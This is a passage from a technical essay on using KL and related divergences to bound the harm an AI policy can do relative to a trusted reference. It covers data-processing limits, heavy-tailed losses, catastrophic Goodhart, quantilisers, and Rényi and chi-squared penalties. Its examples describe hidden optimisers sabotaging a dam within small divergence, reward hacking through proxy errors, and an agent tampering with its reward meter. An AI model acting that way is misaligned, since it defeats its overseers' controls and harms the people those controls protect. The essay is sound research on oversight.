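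The paper also considers *goal revelation*, the mutual information between a person's goal and what happens. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, and a working control panel delivers the intended one 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that reveals nothing about the goal. Goal revelation is then 0.9 bits. If the panel is rewired so that each goal produces the other's outcome, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits because an observer can infer the goal just as well, but the person never succeeds.

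If the person can reliably attain each of several distinct goals, then goal revelation is high, and so is empowerment, because goal revelation can never exceed it. As the failures above show, high empowerment doesn't guarantee high goal revelation, and high goal revelation doesn't guarantee that the person can reliably attain each goal.

To test whether such failures arise only in contrived examples, the paper generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which a person chose among eight actions that led to five outcomes. Every outcome was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches, and nothing was rewired. Empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.75 with goal revelation and 0.58 with the guarantee derived from attainment, where 1 means identical rankings. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments. The paper compares this to a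 coin flip, but the agreement is stronger than that suggests, because random choices among 50 states would match only 2% of the time. The measures tend to move together when every outcome matters to someone, but this gives little reassurance about cases like the dam, where the choice about the gate matters to the whole valley and 1,000 other choices, all of style, matter to nobody.

Impact avoids this problem but is the hardest of the four to specify. If it is measured by counting flooded houses in the valley, the floodway copy has the same impact as the saboteur, because the count omits the city that the floodway protects. Adding the city would fix that, but then someone must decide how many flooded houses a saved hospital is worth. The stylist also has no impact by this count, but if the messages were flood warnings and style B were easier to understand, the choice of style could lead to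 deaths. Relative reachability and attainable utility need no list of what to count, but their penalties are not measured in houses or lives, and they still depend on how the world is described.

### Doing without a single number

Oberman gives a precise reason why measures of ability must sometimes disagree. He represents an agent's options by the set of occupancy measures it can bring about. If one situation offers every option that another does, the agent can do at least as well in it for any utility function. All measures that respect this order agree about such a pair. When neither set of options contains the other, a measure needs further input to rank them, such as a utility function. Oberman's example is a rich person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere.

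A measure of this kind therefore never falls when an operator gains a key to the gate room and loses nothing. But suppose one operator can only answer messages and another can only open the gate. If the outcome is the list of replies together with whether the valley floods, the first has 1,000 bits of empowerment and the second has one, yet the valley's residents have good reason to worry more about the second. Deciding which operator is more worrying requires information about floods as well as about options.

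Oberman uses different measures for the two parties. A person's power is what they can guarantee, and the AI's power is how far it could move the world from the person's default course. He argues that a single symmetric measure would either credit the AI with the person's own resourcefulness or miss messages that close off options without changing anything yet. Using separate measures seems sensible for the dam too. A safety case could give the operator's divergence from a trusted person, list the controls within its reach and estimate the losses if it misused them. The drawback is that someone still has to weigh these measures together and decide, for example, whether a divergence of one bit is acceptable with access to the gate.

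A more modest defence of KL divergence treats it as a one-sided guarantee. A small divergence limits how much more a policy can steer towards any objective than the demonstrator does, but a large divergence does not prove that the policy is harmful. KL divergence requires neither a list of what matters, as an impact measure does, nor knowledge of a hidden optimiser's objective, as a score in bits of optimisation does. It does not limit the demonstrator's own impact, which is acceptable if people have good reasons to trust the demonstrator.

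Because of this generality, any limit loose enough to allow the stylist also allows the saboteur. A developer could avoid this by measuring divergence only over whether the valley floods. The stylist's divergence would then be zero, and the saboteur's would still be ten bits. But this would lose the guarantee's main advantage, because it would protect only against the outcomes that the developer thought to include.

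## How far divergence in actions limits divergence in outcomes

The hope that a small divergence guarantees a small influence rests on several claims, and some of them are much safer than others. One way to set out the argument is this:

1. The divergence between the outcomes of two policies is never larger than the divergence between their actions.
2. If the outcomes diverge little, the policy causes little more harm than the reference does.
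3. The divergence stays small over the whole run, as well as at each step.
4. The bound holds even if the policy contains an optimiser with an objective of its own.
5. The reference behaves as a trustworthy person would.

If all five are true, the policy does little harm beyond what a trustworthy person would have done in its place. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) seek a similar conclusion for an imitator that keeps learning while it acts. Their environment never restarts, so one mistake can lead to completely different events. They still prove an upper limit on the probability of any event under the imitator, provided the event would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted throughout.

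The first premise concerns probabilities and follows from a short proof. It holds even though small causes often have large effects, as when a driver turns the wheel slightly at the wrong moment and ends up in a ditch.

### Two expansions of one divergence

Let x be everything an operator does in a run, and let y be some later state of the world, such as the number of houses still standing after a year. Suppose for now that the operator doesn't react to observations. Then the probability of y given x is the same whether the policy π or the reference ρ chose x.

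An inspector who reads a record of both x and y can take them in either order. The total evidence about which policy acted is the same, so the chain rule gives two expressions for one divergence:

KL(π(x, y) ‖ ρ(x, y)) = KL(π(x) ‖ ρ(x)) + E[ KL(π(y | x) ‖ ρ(y | x)) ]

KL(π(x, y) ‖ ρ(x, y)) = KL(π(y) ‖ ρ(y)) + E[ KL(π(x | y) ‖ ρ(x | y)) ].

The last term of the first line is zero, because the world responds to the same actions in the same way. The last term of the second line can't be negative, because no KL divergence is. Setting the two lines equal gives

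KL(π(y) ‖ ρ(y)) ≤ KL(π(x) ‖ ρ(x)).

This is the data-processing inequality, and the gap between its two sides measures the evidence in the actions that can't be recovered from the outcome. For the stylist, if y is whether the valley floods, the gap is the full 1,000 bits, since a flood is no evidence of style. For the saboteur, the gap is zero because the reference operator's floods come about in exactly the same way, so the gate commands add no evidence once the inspector knows that the valley flooded.

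John Wentworth proved the inequality in this way for a series of layers, each of which influences the next. At the dam, the layers might be the gate commands, the level of the river, the state of the houses and the price of insurance. Applying the same step to each pair of neighbouring layers shows that the divergence cannot grow from one layer to the next. Wentworth equated KL divergence with bits of optimisation, so he read the result as a limit on how much optimisation can reach a distant target.

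The proof is much older. In *Which Processes Satisfy the Second Law?*, the information theorist Thomas Cover used the same two expansions for Markov chains, processes whose next state depends only on the present one. He cited versions of the proof going back to Kullback in 1959. Two copies of a chain that start from different distributions become harder to tell apart with every step, and Cover derived a form of the second law of thermodynamics from this. A reader told Wentworth about the connection and gave the everyday example of tidy rooms not staying tidy.

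Chaos is no exception. However much the twin's run differs in detail from the reference operator's, the divergence between their outcomes is zero.

### The assumption that only the policy differs

The proof assumes that the world responds identically to identical actions, and this can fail when an AI replaces a person. Suppose a supervisor cancels nine in ten of a human operator's commands to open the gate, and the company dismisses the supervisor when it installs an AI that copies the operator exactly. If the human ordered an opening in 1% of runs, floods rise from 0.1% of runs to 1%, although the commands haven't diverged. The inequality holds between the AI and a human who works without a supervisor, but nobody has established that the human is safe without one. People may also respond differently to the same words if they know they are talking to a machine.

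When policies react to what they observe, the inequality holds for the whole trajectory, including the observations, but can fail for the actions alone. In the gate example, the screen shows a new four-digit code in every run. Suppose the reference types a random code, while another operator types the code on the screen. Both type every code equally often in the long run, so the typed codes alone can't distinguish them, even though the second operator opens the gate every time and the reference only one time in 10,000. Given the display, the correct code has probability 1 under the second operator and 1/10,000 under the reference. The lifetime divergence is therefore 13.3 bits, which equals the divergence in whether the gate opens.

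Information can matter even more than this. Wentworth conjectured that a system which observes n more bits can perform at most n more bits of optimisation, measured as a channel capacity, much like empowerment. He then found a counterexample, in which a channel carries a million bits, but only if the sender also supplies a random 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, while one who has seen it gets the full million through. A limit on lifetime divergence still covers this case. Relative to a sender who types at random, supplying the right password and a chosen message takes 1,000,050 bits of divergence in actions, and the arrival of that message is also a divergence of 1,000,050 bits in outcomes.

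The layers also have to be complete. Suppose an operator leaves the gate alone but tells the residents before a storm that they are safe. The river behaves as it would under the reference policy, yet more people drown. Divergence in the river's level therefore doesn't limit divergence in deaths, because some of the operator's influence bypasses the river. Relatedly, Cover warns that lumping the states of a process together can destroy the Markov property.

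One reader asked whether Wentworth had assumed that nothing else in the world optimises. He replied that other optimisers may exist as long as the differences between the two cases originate with the optimiser under study. A small example, adapted from another reader's, shows why KL divergence is the right quantity for such a theorem. A machine receives a whole number from 1 to 128. It divides numbers up to 64 by four and larger numbers by two, then rounds up. The reference picks a number at random from the whole range, and the policy picks one at random from the first 64. The policy's choice diverges from the reference by one bit, and so does the machine's output. The uncertainty about the input also falls by one bit, but the uncertainty about the output falls by 1.5 bits, from 5.5 to 4. Unlike KL divergence, the reduction in uncertainty can therefore be larger for outcomes than for the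 actions that produce them.

### A game, an idle player and a few lines of code

The discussion of Wentworth's theorem began with a question about an online game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second, so a player can enter up to 36 million bits in an hour. If the reference policy presses keys at random, any outcome a perfect player could guarantee in that hour, such as every character falling dead at once, already has a probability of at least 2^−36,000,000. Wentworth confirmed that this intuition was correct.

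Another reader objected to using random keys as the reference. When a player walks away, the game receives no input, so a realistic reference would be constant. Every key press would then have probability zero under the reference, the divergence would be infinite, and the bound would place no limit on outcomes. The reader also considered the bound trivial with random keys, because someone who enters a sequence that had probability p can obviously make certain only what already had a probability of at least p. Wentworth had deliberately left the choice of reference open. A third reader suggested an "instinctual" player, perhaps a simple statistical model of which keys people tend to press.

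The objection to a constant reference is correct, and Armstrong and Levinstein rejected KL divergence from inaction on similar grounds. It is weaker when the reference is a human demonstrator, because a person has some chance of taking most ordinary actions. A guarantee is no worse for being easy to check, and the simple argument doesn't prove this one in every case. It covers a policy that always enters the same sequence, but it doesn't give the limit for a policy like the gambler, which behaves normally in most runs and only sometimes does something else.

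The hardest objection concerned a person who sends a remote server a few lines of code, enough to start a superintelligence that reshapes every aspect of the world. By Wentworth's measure this is a fairly small amount of optimisation, because the chance of typing those lines at random isn't astronomically small. Wentworth agreed, but replied that the sender doesn't get to choose what the superintelligence aims for. Specifying a target would take more bits, and without them the sender still can't, in a sense, steer the world anywhere it wasn't already likely to go.

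Suppose, for illustration, that 1,024 programs would each start a superintelligence with a different objective, and that each program is 100 characters long, written in an alphabet of 64. A random typist would produce any given one with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. Starting any one of the superintelligences therefore takes 590 bits, and choosing the objective takes ten more. Wentworth is right that steering towards a particular future takes extra bits, but 590 of the 600 are needed to start a superintelligence at all. If most of the 1,024 objectives would be ruinous, someone who wants ruin doesn't need to choose among them.

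The example is consistent with the theorem, because the reshaped world had a probability of at least 2⁻⁵⁹⁰ under the random typist. It shows that the theorem limits *steering* but not the size of an *effect*. A policy close to the reference can't make an improbable future likely, but the inequality doesn't depend on how much that future differs from the present.

The protection also depends heavily on the reference. A policy within ten bits of the random typist has almost no chance of uploading a working program. If the reference is instead a programmer who would upload such a program in one session out of 1,000, a policy within ten bits of it can upload the program every time.

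### The limit for a single event

To find out how much a given divergence allows, reduce the outcome to whether one event happens. Say the event has probability p under the policy and q under the reference, and let D be the lifetime divergence in nats. Discarding everything else can't raise the divergence, so

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ D.

The left side is the least divergence needed to raise an event's probability from q to p, as discussed earlier. The data-processing inequality implies that any policy that raises the probability this much must diverge from the reference policy by at least that amount, even if it affects the event through a long chain of causes.

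A simpler version gives p directly. The left side is the sum of three parts:

- p ln(1/q)
- (1 − p) ln[1/(1 − q)], which is never negative
- p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is never below −ln 2, because a yes-or-no event has at most one bit of uncertainty.

Dropping the middle part and putting the last at its minimum gives

p ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) use this derivation in *Fano's inequality for random variables* to introduce their extensions of Fano's inequality, a standard limit on how often a statistician can pick the right hypothesis out of many.

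If the reference policy causes an event in one run out of a billion, ln(1/q) is 20.7. A divergence of 2 nats then limits p to at most 0.13 by the simple formula and 0.11 by the exact one. A divergence of 20.7 nats, or about 30 bits, allows p to reach 1. The table gives exact limits for this event and two more common ones.

| Lifetime divergence | Reference probability 0.000000001 | Reference probability 0.001 | Reference probability 0.1 |
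|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.0008 | 0.008 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 nats | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.26 |
| 2 nats | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.95 |

A policy that controls the event directly can reach every figure in the table, so any tighter limit must depend on more than D and q.

The guarantee is strongest for events that the reference almost never causes. If the reference causes an event with probability q, a policy must diverge from it by at least ln(1/q) nats to make the event certain. This minimum grows as q shrinks, and a policy that diverges by less can only cause the event in some of its runs. The guarantee is weak for things that the reference does now and then. A salesman who misleads one customer in ten is only 2.3 nats away from misleading all of them. Much ordinary misconduct falls into this category, because people sometimes lie, cut corners and leave doors unlocked.

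The protection grows slowly as an event becomes rarer under the reference policy, because it depends on the logarithm of q. To keep an event below 1% for every policy within 2 nats, the reference would have to cause it less than once in 10⁸⁹ runs. At 0.1 nats, a rate of once in 6 million runs is low enough. The limits also look much worse as ratios of probabilities. A divergence of 0.01 nats can make the one-in-a-billion event 800,000 times more probable, but it can't double the probability of an event that the reference causes one time in ten.

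How rare an event is depends on how broadly one defines it. Suppose there are a million different disasters, each with a reference probability of one in a billion, and no two can happen in the same run. A policy within 2 nats of the reference can cause any particular disaster with a probability of at most 0.11. But the reference probability that at least one of them happens is 0.001, and a policy within the same 2 nats can raise that to 0.39. For the same divergence, a policy that aims for any of the disasters can therefore succeed with a higher probability than one that aims for a specific disaster.

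It is also hard to know q. If a demonstrator completes 10,000 runs without a flood, we can say with 95% confidence only that the probability of a flood is below about 0.0003. If q is 0.0003, a divergence of 2 nats allows a flood with a probability of 0.32. Showing by observation alone that q is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion runs without a flood, so such a claim has to rest on some understanding of the demonstrator. Errors in q have a much smaller effect on the limit, because the limit depends on the logarithm of q. Here, overestimating q by a factor of 300,000 roughly triples the limit.

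### Limits on any bounded utility

A developer may not know which events to worry about, or may care about degrees of damage. Pinsker's inequality covers all events at once, since it limits the total variation distance, which is the largest change in any event's probability, to √(D/2). This limit is hard to improve for small divergences. *On f-Divergences* (2018) notes that its constant is the best possible and that the least divergence for a given small gap grows with the square of the gap. Guaranteeing that every event stays within one percentage point of its reference probability therefore requires a divergence of at most 0.0002 nats. Events that the reference policy causes about half the time come closest to the limit. For rarer events, the limit is looser than necessary because it ignores how likely the event is under the reference policy.

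For large divergences Pinsker's inequality becomes useless. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points out that at 2 nats the limit reaches 1, which is true of any two distributions. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a limit that stays below 1 at any finite divergence:

√(1 − e⁻ᴰ).

At 0.1 nats, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound allows a gap of 0.31, compared with 0.22 from Pinsker. At 2 nats it allows 0.93, compared with 1. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) puts the point where Bretagnolle–Huber becomes tighter at about 1.6 nats. The bound is still weak at large divergences, guaranteeing only that the gap is below 0.99998 at 10 nats.

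As with the houses, multiplying by the range turns either limit into one on expected utility. For a utility function u whose values lie in a range of width B,

|E_π[u] − E_ρ[u]| ≤ B × min( √(D/2), √(1 − e⁻ᴰ) ).

This bound holds for every utility function with that range, including those nobody has written down. In the valley of 1,000 houses, a policy that diverges from the reference by 0.1 nats can destroy, on average, at most 224 more houses than the reference does.

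That figure is far too high when the reference seldom does damage. Gerchinovitz and colleagues present a sharper inequality, which Garivier and others had proved for KL divergence. If the utility is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its averages under the policy and the reference satisfy the same formula as the probabilities p and q of a single event.

To prove this, we turn the utility into an event. After each run, we draw a random number between 0 and 1, and the run passes if the number is at or below its utility. A run with a utility of 0.3 passes with probability 0.3, so the overall probability of passing equals the expected utility. The draw works the same way under both policies, so it adds nothing to the divergence. The limit for a single event therefore applies to the probability of passing, and so to the expected utility.

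The limits in the table's second column also apply to the average number of houses destroyed. The reference operator destroys one house per run on average, which is 0.001 of the maximum. A policy within 0.1 nats of the reference destroys at most 37 on average. That is only 36 more than the reference, whereas the limit under Pinsker's inequality is 224 more. For the gambler, whose divergence is 0.014 nats, the limit on the extra loss falls from 84 houses to nine, which is exactly the extra loss that the gambler causes. These limits hold whether the houses are destroyed all at once in a rare flood or a few at a time, as long as the total can't exceed 1,000.

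The improvement disappears when the reference's average lies near the middle of the range. If a demonstrator achieves half of the maximum utility by some measure, both methods give a limit of 72% for a policy within 0.1 nats. So a small divergence can leave a hidden optimiser considerable room to pursue an objective that the demonstrator already serves fairly well, but little room to pursue one that the demonstrator hardly ever advances. All these limits are proportional to B, and none applies to losses with no upper bound.

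## Rare outcomes with high stakes

A flood in the valley can destroy at most 1,000 houses, so a policy that stays very close to the reference can't do much extra damage on average. Some losses have no limit, or one too high to matter. For these, the argument's second premise, that a small divergence in outcomes means little extra harm, can fail completely. Whether it fails depends on how quickly the probability of a loss under the reference falls as the loss gets larger.

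Suppose that every run under the reference policy loses at least 1, and loses more than x with probability 1/x². One run in 100 then loses more than 10, and the mean loss is 2. Another policy makes every loss above a million more probable by the same factor, raising the total probability of such losses from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. It otherwise behaves like the reference. The formula for a single event gives a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. But losses above a million average two million, so they now add 20 to the mean loss, which rises from 2 to 22.

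An inspector would wait 100,000 runs on average for the first of these losses, and until then the record would slightly favour the reference. Going further out makes the change even harder to notice:

| Losses made more probable | Probability under the reference | Probability under the policy | Divergence | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above a million | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00015 nats | 22 |
| Above a billion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.00000022 nats | 22 |
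| Above a billion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00029 nats | 20,002 |

Raising the mean by the same amount takes nearly 700 times less divergence with a threshold of a billion than with a threshold of a million. About twice the original divergence would instead produce a thousand times the extra loss.

Real losses always have some upper limit, but a high limit still allows a large increase in the mean loss. If every loss above a billion counts as a billion, the bound for bounded utilities limits a policy within 0.00015 nats of the reference to a mean loss of about 18,500. Such a policy can actually reach a mean loss of about 5,300, compared with 2 for the reference.

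### Why the price can fall to zero

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(ax) times that probability grows without limit for every a > 0. Otherwise the distribution is light-tailed. The power law above is heavy-tailed, and a bell curve is light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the example is typical of heavy tails. If the reference distribution is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence below ε from the reference. The paper is about rewards, but the same mathematics applies to losses.

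The proof uses the same construction as the example. Choose a threshold t and write T(t) for the reference's probability of exceeding it. Raise that probability to c/t, where c is a constant, by scaling up everything above t and scaling down everything below. Outcomes above t average more than t, so a probability of c/t adds at least about c to the mean. The divergence is at most about

(c/t) × ln(1/T(t)).

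For a heavy tail and any positive a, ln(1/T(t)) stays below a·t once t is large enough, so the divergence falls below a·c. Since a can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero as t grows, while the gain in the mean stays at c or more. This holds for any constant c, however large.

The same calculation shows why light tails are safer. If the probability of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ, then ln(1/T(t)) is t, and the divergence needed for a given gain stays near c nats however large t is. For a bell curve, ln(1/T(t)) grows roughly with the square of t, so the same gain requires more divergence as t increases.

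Kwa and colleagues also proved that when the loss has a light tail, a limit on the divergence limits the mean loss, and the change in the mean goes to zero as the divergence does. The way to raise the mean loss by a given amount with the least divergence is to multiply the probability of each loss L by a factor proportional to e^(sL), for some s > 0. With a light tail, the average of e^(sL) under the reference is finite when s is small enough. With a heavy tail, it is infinite for every positive s, so this reweighting is impossible.

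For many light-tailed losses there is a simple explicit bound. Call a loss sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if the reference average of e^(s(L − mean)) is at most e^(s²σ²/2) for every s. A bell curve with standard deviation σ satisfies this exactly. Applying the inequality that earlier limited the bits of optimisation to s(L − mean), then dividing by s, gives

rise in the mean ≤ D/s + sσ²/2.

The best choice of s is √(2D)/σ, which gives

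rise in the mean ≤ σ√(2D).

This is the same limit that Aouad and colleagues derived for normally distributed rewards. At a divergence of 0.00015 nats, it caps the rise at about 0.017 standard deviations. A loss confined to a range of width B is sub-Gaussian with σ = B/2, so the formula becomes the Pinsker limit for bounded utilities.

A version of this bound that uses mutual information in place of D also fails under heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a selector that chooses one of n numbers drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. It picks the largest with a probability proportional to 1/ln n, and otherwise picks one at random. As n grows, the mutual information between the numbers and the choice stays bounded, but the expected value of the chosen number grows without limit.

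### Who controls the size of the loss

These results are about distributions of outcomes, and a policy may not be able to produce the distribution it needs. Kwa and colleagues therefore proved a separate theorem for settings where the environment adds no randomness and the reward depends only on the final state. A language model writing an answer fits because each token extends the text and the reward model scores the finished text. The model can make any text more or less probable, so it can multiply the probability of every high-scoring text by the same factor. The lifetime divergence then equals the divergence between the reward distributions, so it too can be close to zero.

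An operator has much less control when the damage depends on rain that the operator can't foresee. Suppose opening the gate causes damage that follows a power law with a mean of 2,000. The reference opens the gate in one run out of 1,000, so its mean loss is 2. Another operator can open the gate more often but can't pick the runs in which opening it would do the most damage. With a divergence of 0.00015 nats, this operator can raise the mean loss only to about 3.2, even though the damage has a heavy tail. So a heavy tail is dangerous when the policy can choose, or at least predict, which runs end in it.

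### When the reward has the heavy tail

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in a language model trained on an imperfect reward. They wrote the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. If X is heavy-tailed and V is light-tailed, a policy can achieve an enormous proxy reward with almost no divergence, while its true utility is about the same as the base model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

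"Catastrophic" is perhaps too strong a word here. Since V is light-tailed, a small divergence still keeps the true utility close to the base model's, so training has been useless but not necessarily harmful. It is more serious when the harm itself has a heavy tail, as in the power-law example.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true utility, and the utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true utility without limit. But independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it. In one of their counterexamples, the true utility, V, follows a standard normal distribution. The error is zero except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it follows a wider normal distribution. Answers with very high scores then come almost entirely from this middle range, so selecting harder for the score leaves the true utility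 at no more than about 1.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found a similar effect for questions with definite right answers. In their model, the scores of right and wrong answers follow separate bell curves. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n sampling first improves accuracy and then ruins it. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly

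n = exp[ (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ].

For example, suppose right answers score one point higher than wrong ones on average, and the standard deviation is 1 for right answers and 1.25 for wrong ones. The crossover then comes at about 3,000 draws, or 7 nats of divergence. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, it comes after only seven draws. Light tails in the reward are therefore not enough to make optimisation safe, although the damage in this example is bounded because the worst outcome is a wrong answer.

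### The tails of real reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and Starling 7B-alpha. The OpenAssistant model's scores for 30,000 random token strings looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, but random strings are a less realistic reference than a chat model.

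Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for strings that Starling would score highly. The best one scored only about 2.6 points above Llama's average, and Llama's log-probability of writing it was about −1,340. A policy that used this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would raise average reward by only 0.026, with a divergence of 13.35 nats. Conditioning on high reward would raise it far more for the same divergence, which is enough to keep only the highest-scoring one in 600,000 of Llama's answers.

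Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence has limits. Their search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it could have missed much higher rewards. A light-tailed total score also suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Even if a dangerous policy exists near the base model, though, training won't necessarily find it. The researchers think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence. Developers could also rule out heavy tails by limiting the reward to a fixed range, but this causes problems when large values matter. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

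Later work mostly agrees that reward models have light tails in ordinary use, but heavier ones under attack. Zhang and colleagues report that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. When they trained a policy to find token strings that a reward model overrates, even nonsensical ones, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a bell curve's. Measurements on ordinary text may therefore be a poor guide to the rewards that a strong optimiser would find.

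### A cap on the probability ratio

KL divergence fails for heavy tails because it depends only on the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. In the opening example, the policy makes the largest losses ten million times more likely, but the log-ratio for each of those losses is only 16 nats. Capping the ratio itself is a more direct approach.

Jessica Taylor proposed a method of this kind at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea with the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it crashes the market. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantiliser as an agent that ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. With q = 0.01 and a human trader as the base, it would act as the trader does in the best 1% of cases.

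No action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the base distribution. For any cost that is never negative, this gives

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × the reference's expected cost,

because every term in the average grows by at most that factor. The guarantee requires no assumption about tails beyond a finite mean. In the power-law world, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 has a mean loss of at most 20. It also needs no list of possible costs, which matters if the designer has forgotten some of them. *When to use quantilization* justifies relying on the reference by arguing that teachers may leave some failures out of a reward function, but should not leave out mistakes that they themselves often make.

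This protection is the best possible if nothing else is known about the cost. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* assumes that an adversary may choose any non-negative cost whose average under the reference is at most 1. The adversary would put the whole cost on whatever the policy has made most probable relative to the reference, so the worst expected cost equals the largest probability ratio. Among policies with the same cap on that ratio, the quantiliser achieves the highest expected utility because it uses the full ratio on the best actions. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for computing such policies in small decision problems that unfold over time.

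The saboteur at the dam is a quantiliser with the reference operator as its base distribution, a utility function that ranks floods highest, and q = 0.001. It destroys 1,000 houses per run, which is 1/q, or 1,000, times the reference's average. A quantiliser is therefore safe only if the reference's expected harm would still be acceptable when multiplied by 1/q. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. It picks one of n draws from the reference, and that draw can't do more harm than all n together, so its expected harm is at most n times the reference's.

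Capping the ratio loses little reward when the reward follows a bell curve. A quantiliser with q = 0.001 has a divergence of 6.9 nats and gains about 3.4 standard deviations, compared with at most 3.7 for any policy with that divergence. The greater drawback is that the cap keeps rare successes rare. If a researcher finds a proof in one attempt out of a million, a cap of 1,000 allows a success rate of at most one in 1,000.

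Lowering q can also stop helping. Kwa and colleagues studied optimisation that conditions on high reward, as a quantiliser does, too. When the error is independent of the true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, an extremely high score is almost always due to the error. As the threshold rises, the expected true utility falls back to the reference's average.

### Chi-squared and Rényi divergence

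The chi-squared divergence lies between KL divergence and a cap on the ratio. It is the average of the ratio π/ρ over the policy's runs, minus 1:

χ² = E_π[π/ρ] − 1.

Since it averages the ratio and not its logarithm, a policy that makes a rare event vastly more probable pays much more for it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

change in the mean loss ≤ √(χ² × variance of the loss under the reference).

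The variance must be finite, which rules out the pure power law in the example. If losses are capped at a billion, a chi-squared limit of 0.01 allows the mean to rise by at most 0.62, while a KL limit of 0.01 nats would allow it to reach about 300,000.

The same inequality limits the harm from a faulty reward. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses it to bound a policy's average reward error by √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error under the reference. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a guaranteed improvement in true reward from a chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures.

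A chi-squared penalty slows progress when high rewards are genuine. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by an exponential function of the reward. Under a chi-squared penalty, the function is linear, so exceptional answers gain much less over good ones. Hsu and colleagues saw this trade-off when language models chose among up to 1,024 answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Best-of-n often began to lose true reward as the number of answers grew. A chi-squared rule avoided the decline but stopped improving early.

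Their own method estimates how the scores for each prompt are distributed near the top and adjusts the penalty accordingly. This distribution varied widely from prompt to prompt, and the method reached higher true rewards than the chi-squared rule. However, their scores are bounded, and they call a tail "heavy" when many answers score close to the maximum. This differs from the property in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, so their results don't show that unbounded heavy tails are common.

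Rényi divergence connects these measures. For an order α above 1 it is

D_α = ln E_ρ[(π/ρ)^α] / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as α goes to infinity. Bounding a higher-order divergence protects against heavier tails. An order above 2 is enough for the uncapped power law. At order 3, for instance, a divergence of 0.1 nats keeps the mean loss below 2.7.

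Zhang and colleagues tested this family on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They made the proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to a power of up to 10, which left the ranking of answers unchanged, and used a stronger reward model as the judge. With a KL penalty, the judge's scores rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, they rose and levelled off. But the penalty had the same weight at every order, and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so some of the benefit may come from penalising change more heavily overall rather than from better treatment of the tail.

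### Total variation

A limit on total variation offers the least protection against rare disasters. A limit of 0.01 lets a policy do things in one run out of 100 that the reference never does, so the expected loss can be arbitrarily large unless losses are bounded.

Cohen and colleagues proved that a reward-maximising agent with a limit on its total variation distance from the reference policy makes only reward-optimal actions more probable. This follows because moving 1% of the probability uses the same amount of the limit whichever action receives it, so the agent has no reason to move any to the second-best action. Suppose a dam operator's reward is the reading on a power meter, and tampering with the meter gives the highest reading. Under a 1% limit, the agent would tamper in 1% of runs and run the turbines no better in the rest. Under a KL penalty, it would also make moderately good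 actions more probable, and it could not tamper at all if the reference policy never did.

Total variation is also restrictive where change would be useful. A limit of 0.01 can raise a one-in-1,000 success to only 1.1%.

| Quantity limited | Guarantee for the expected loss | Condition on the losses | Amount needed to make a 1-in-1,000 event certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence D | Rises by at most σ√(2D) | Sub-Gaussian under the reference | 6.9 nats |
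| Chi-squared χ² | Rises by at most √(χ² × variance) | Finite variance under the reference | 999 |
| Largest ratio k | At most k times the reference's | Never negative, finite mean under the reference | 1,000 |
| Total variation δ | Rises by at most δ × range | Bounded | 0.999 |

The last column applies to good outcomes, such as a cure for a disease, as well as bad ones, such as a flood. If a developer caps the ratio at ten to keep the expected loss within ten times the reference policy's, a success with a 1-in-1,000 chance under the reference policy can have at most a 1-in-100 chance under the capped policy.

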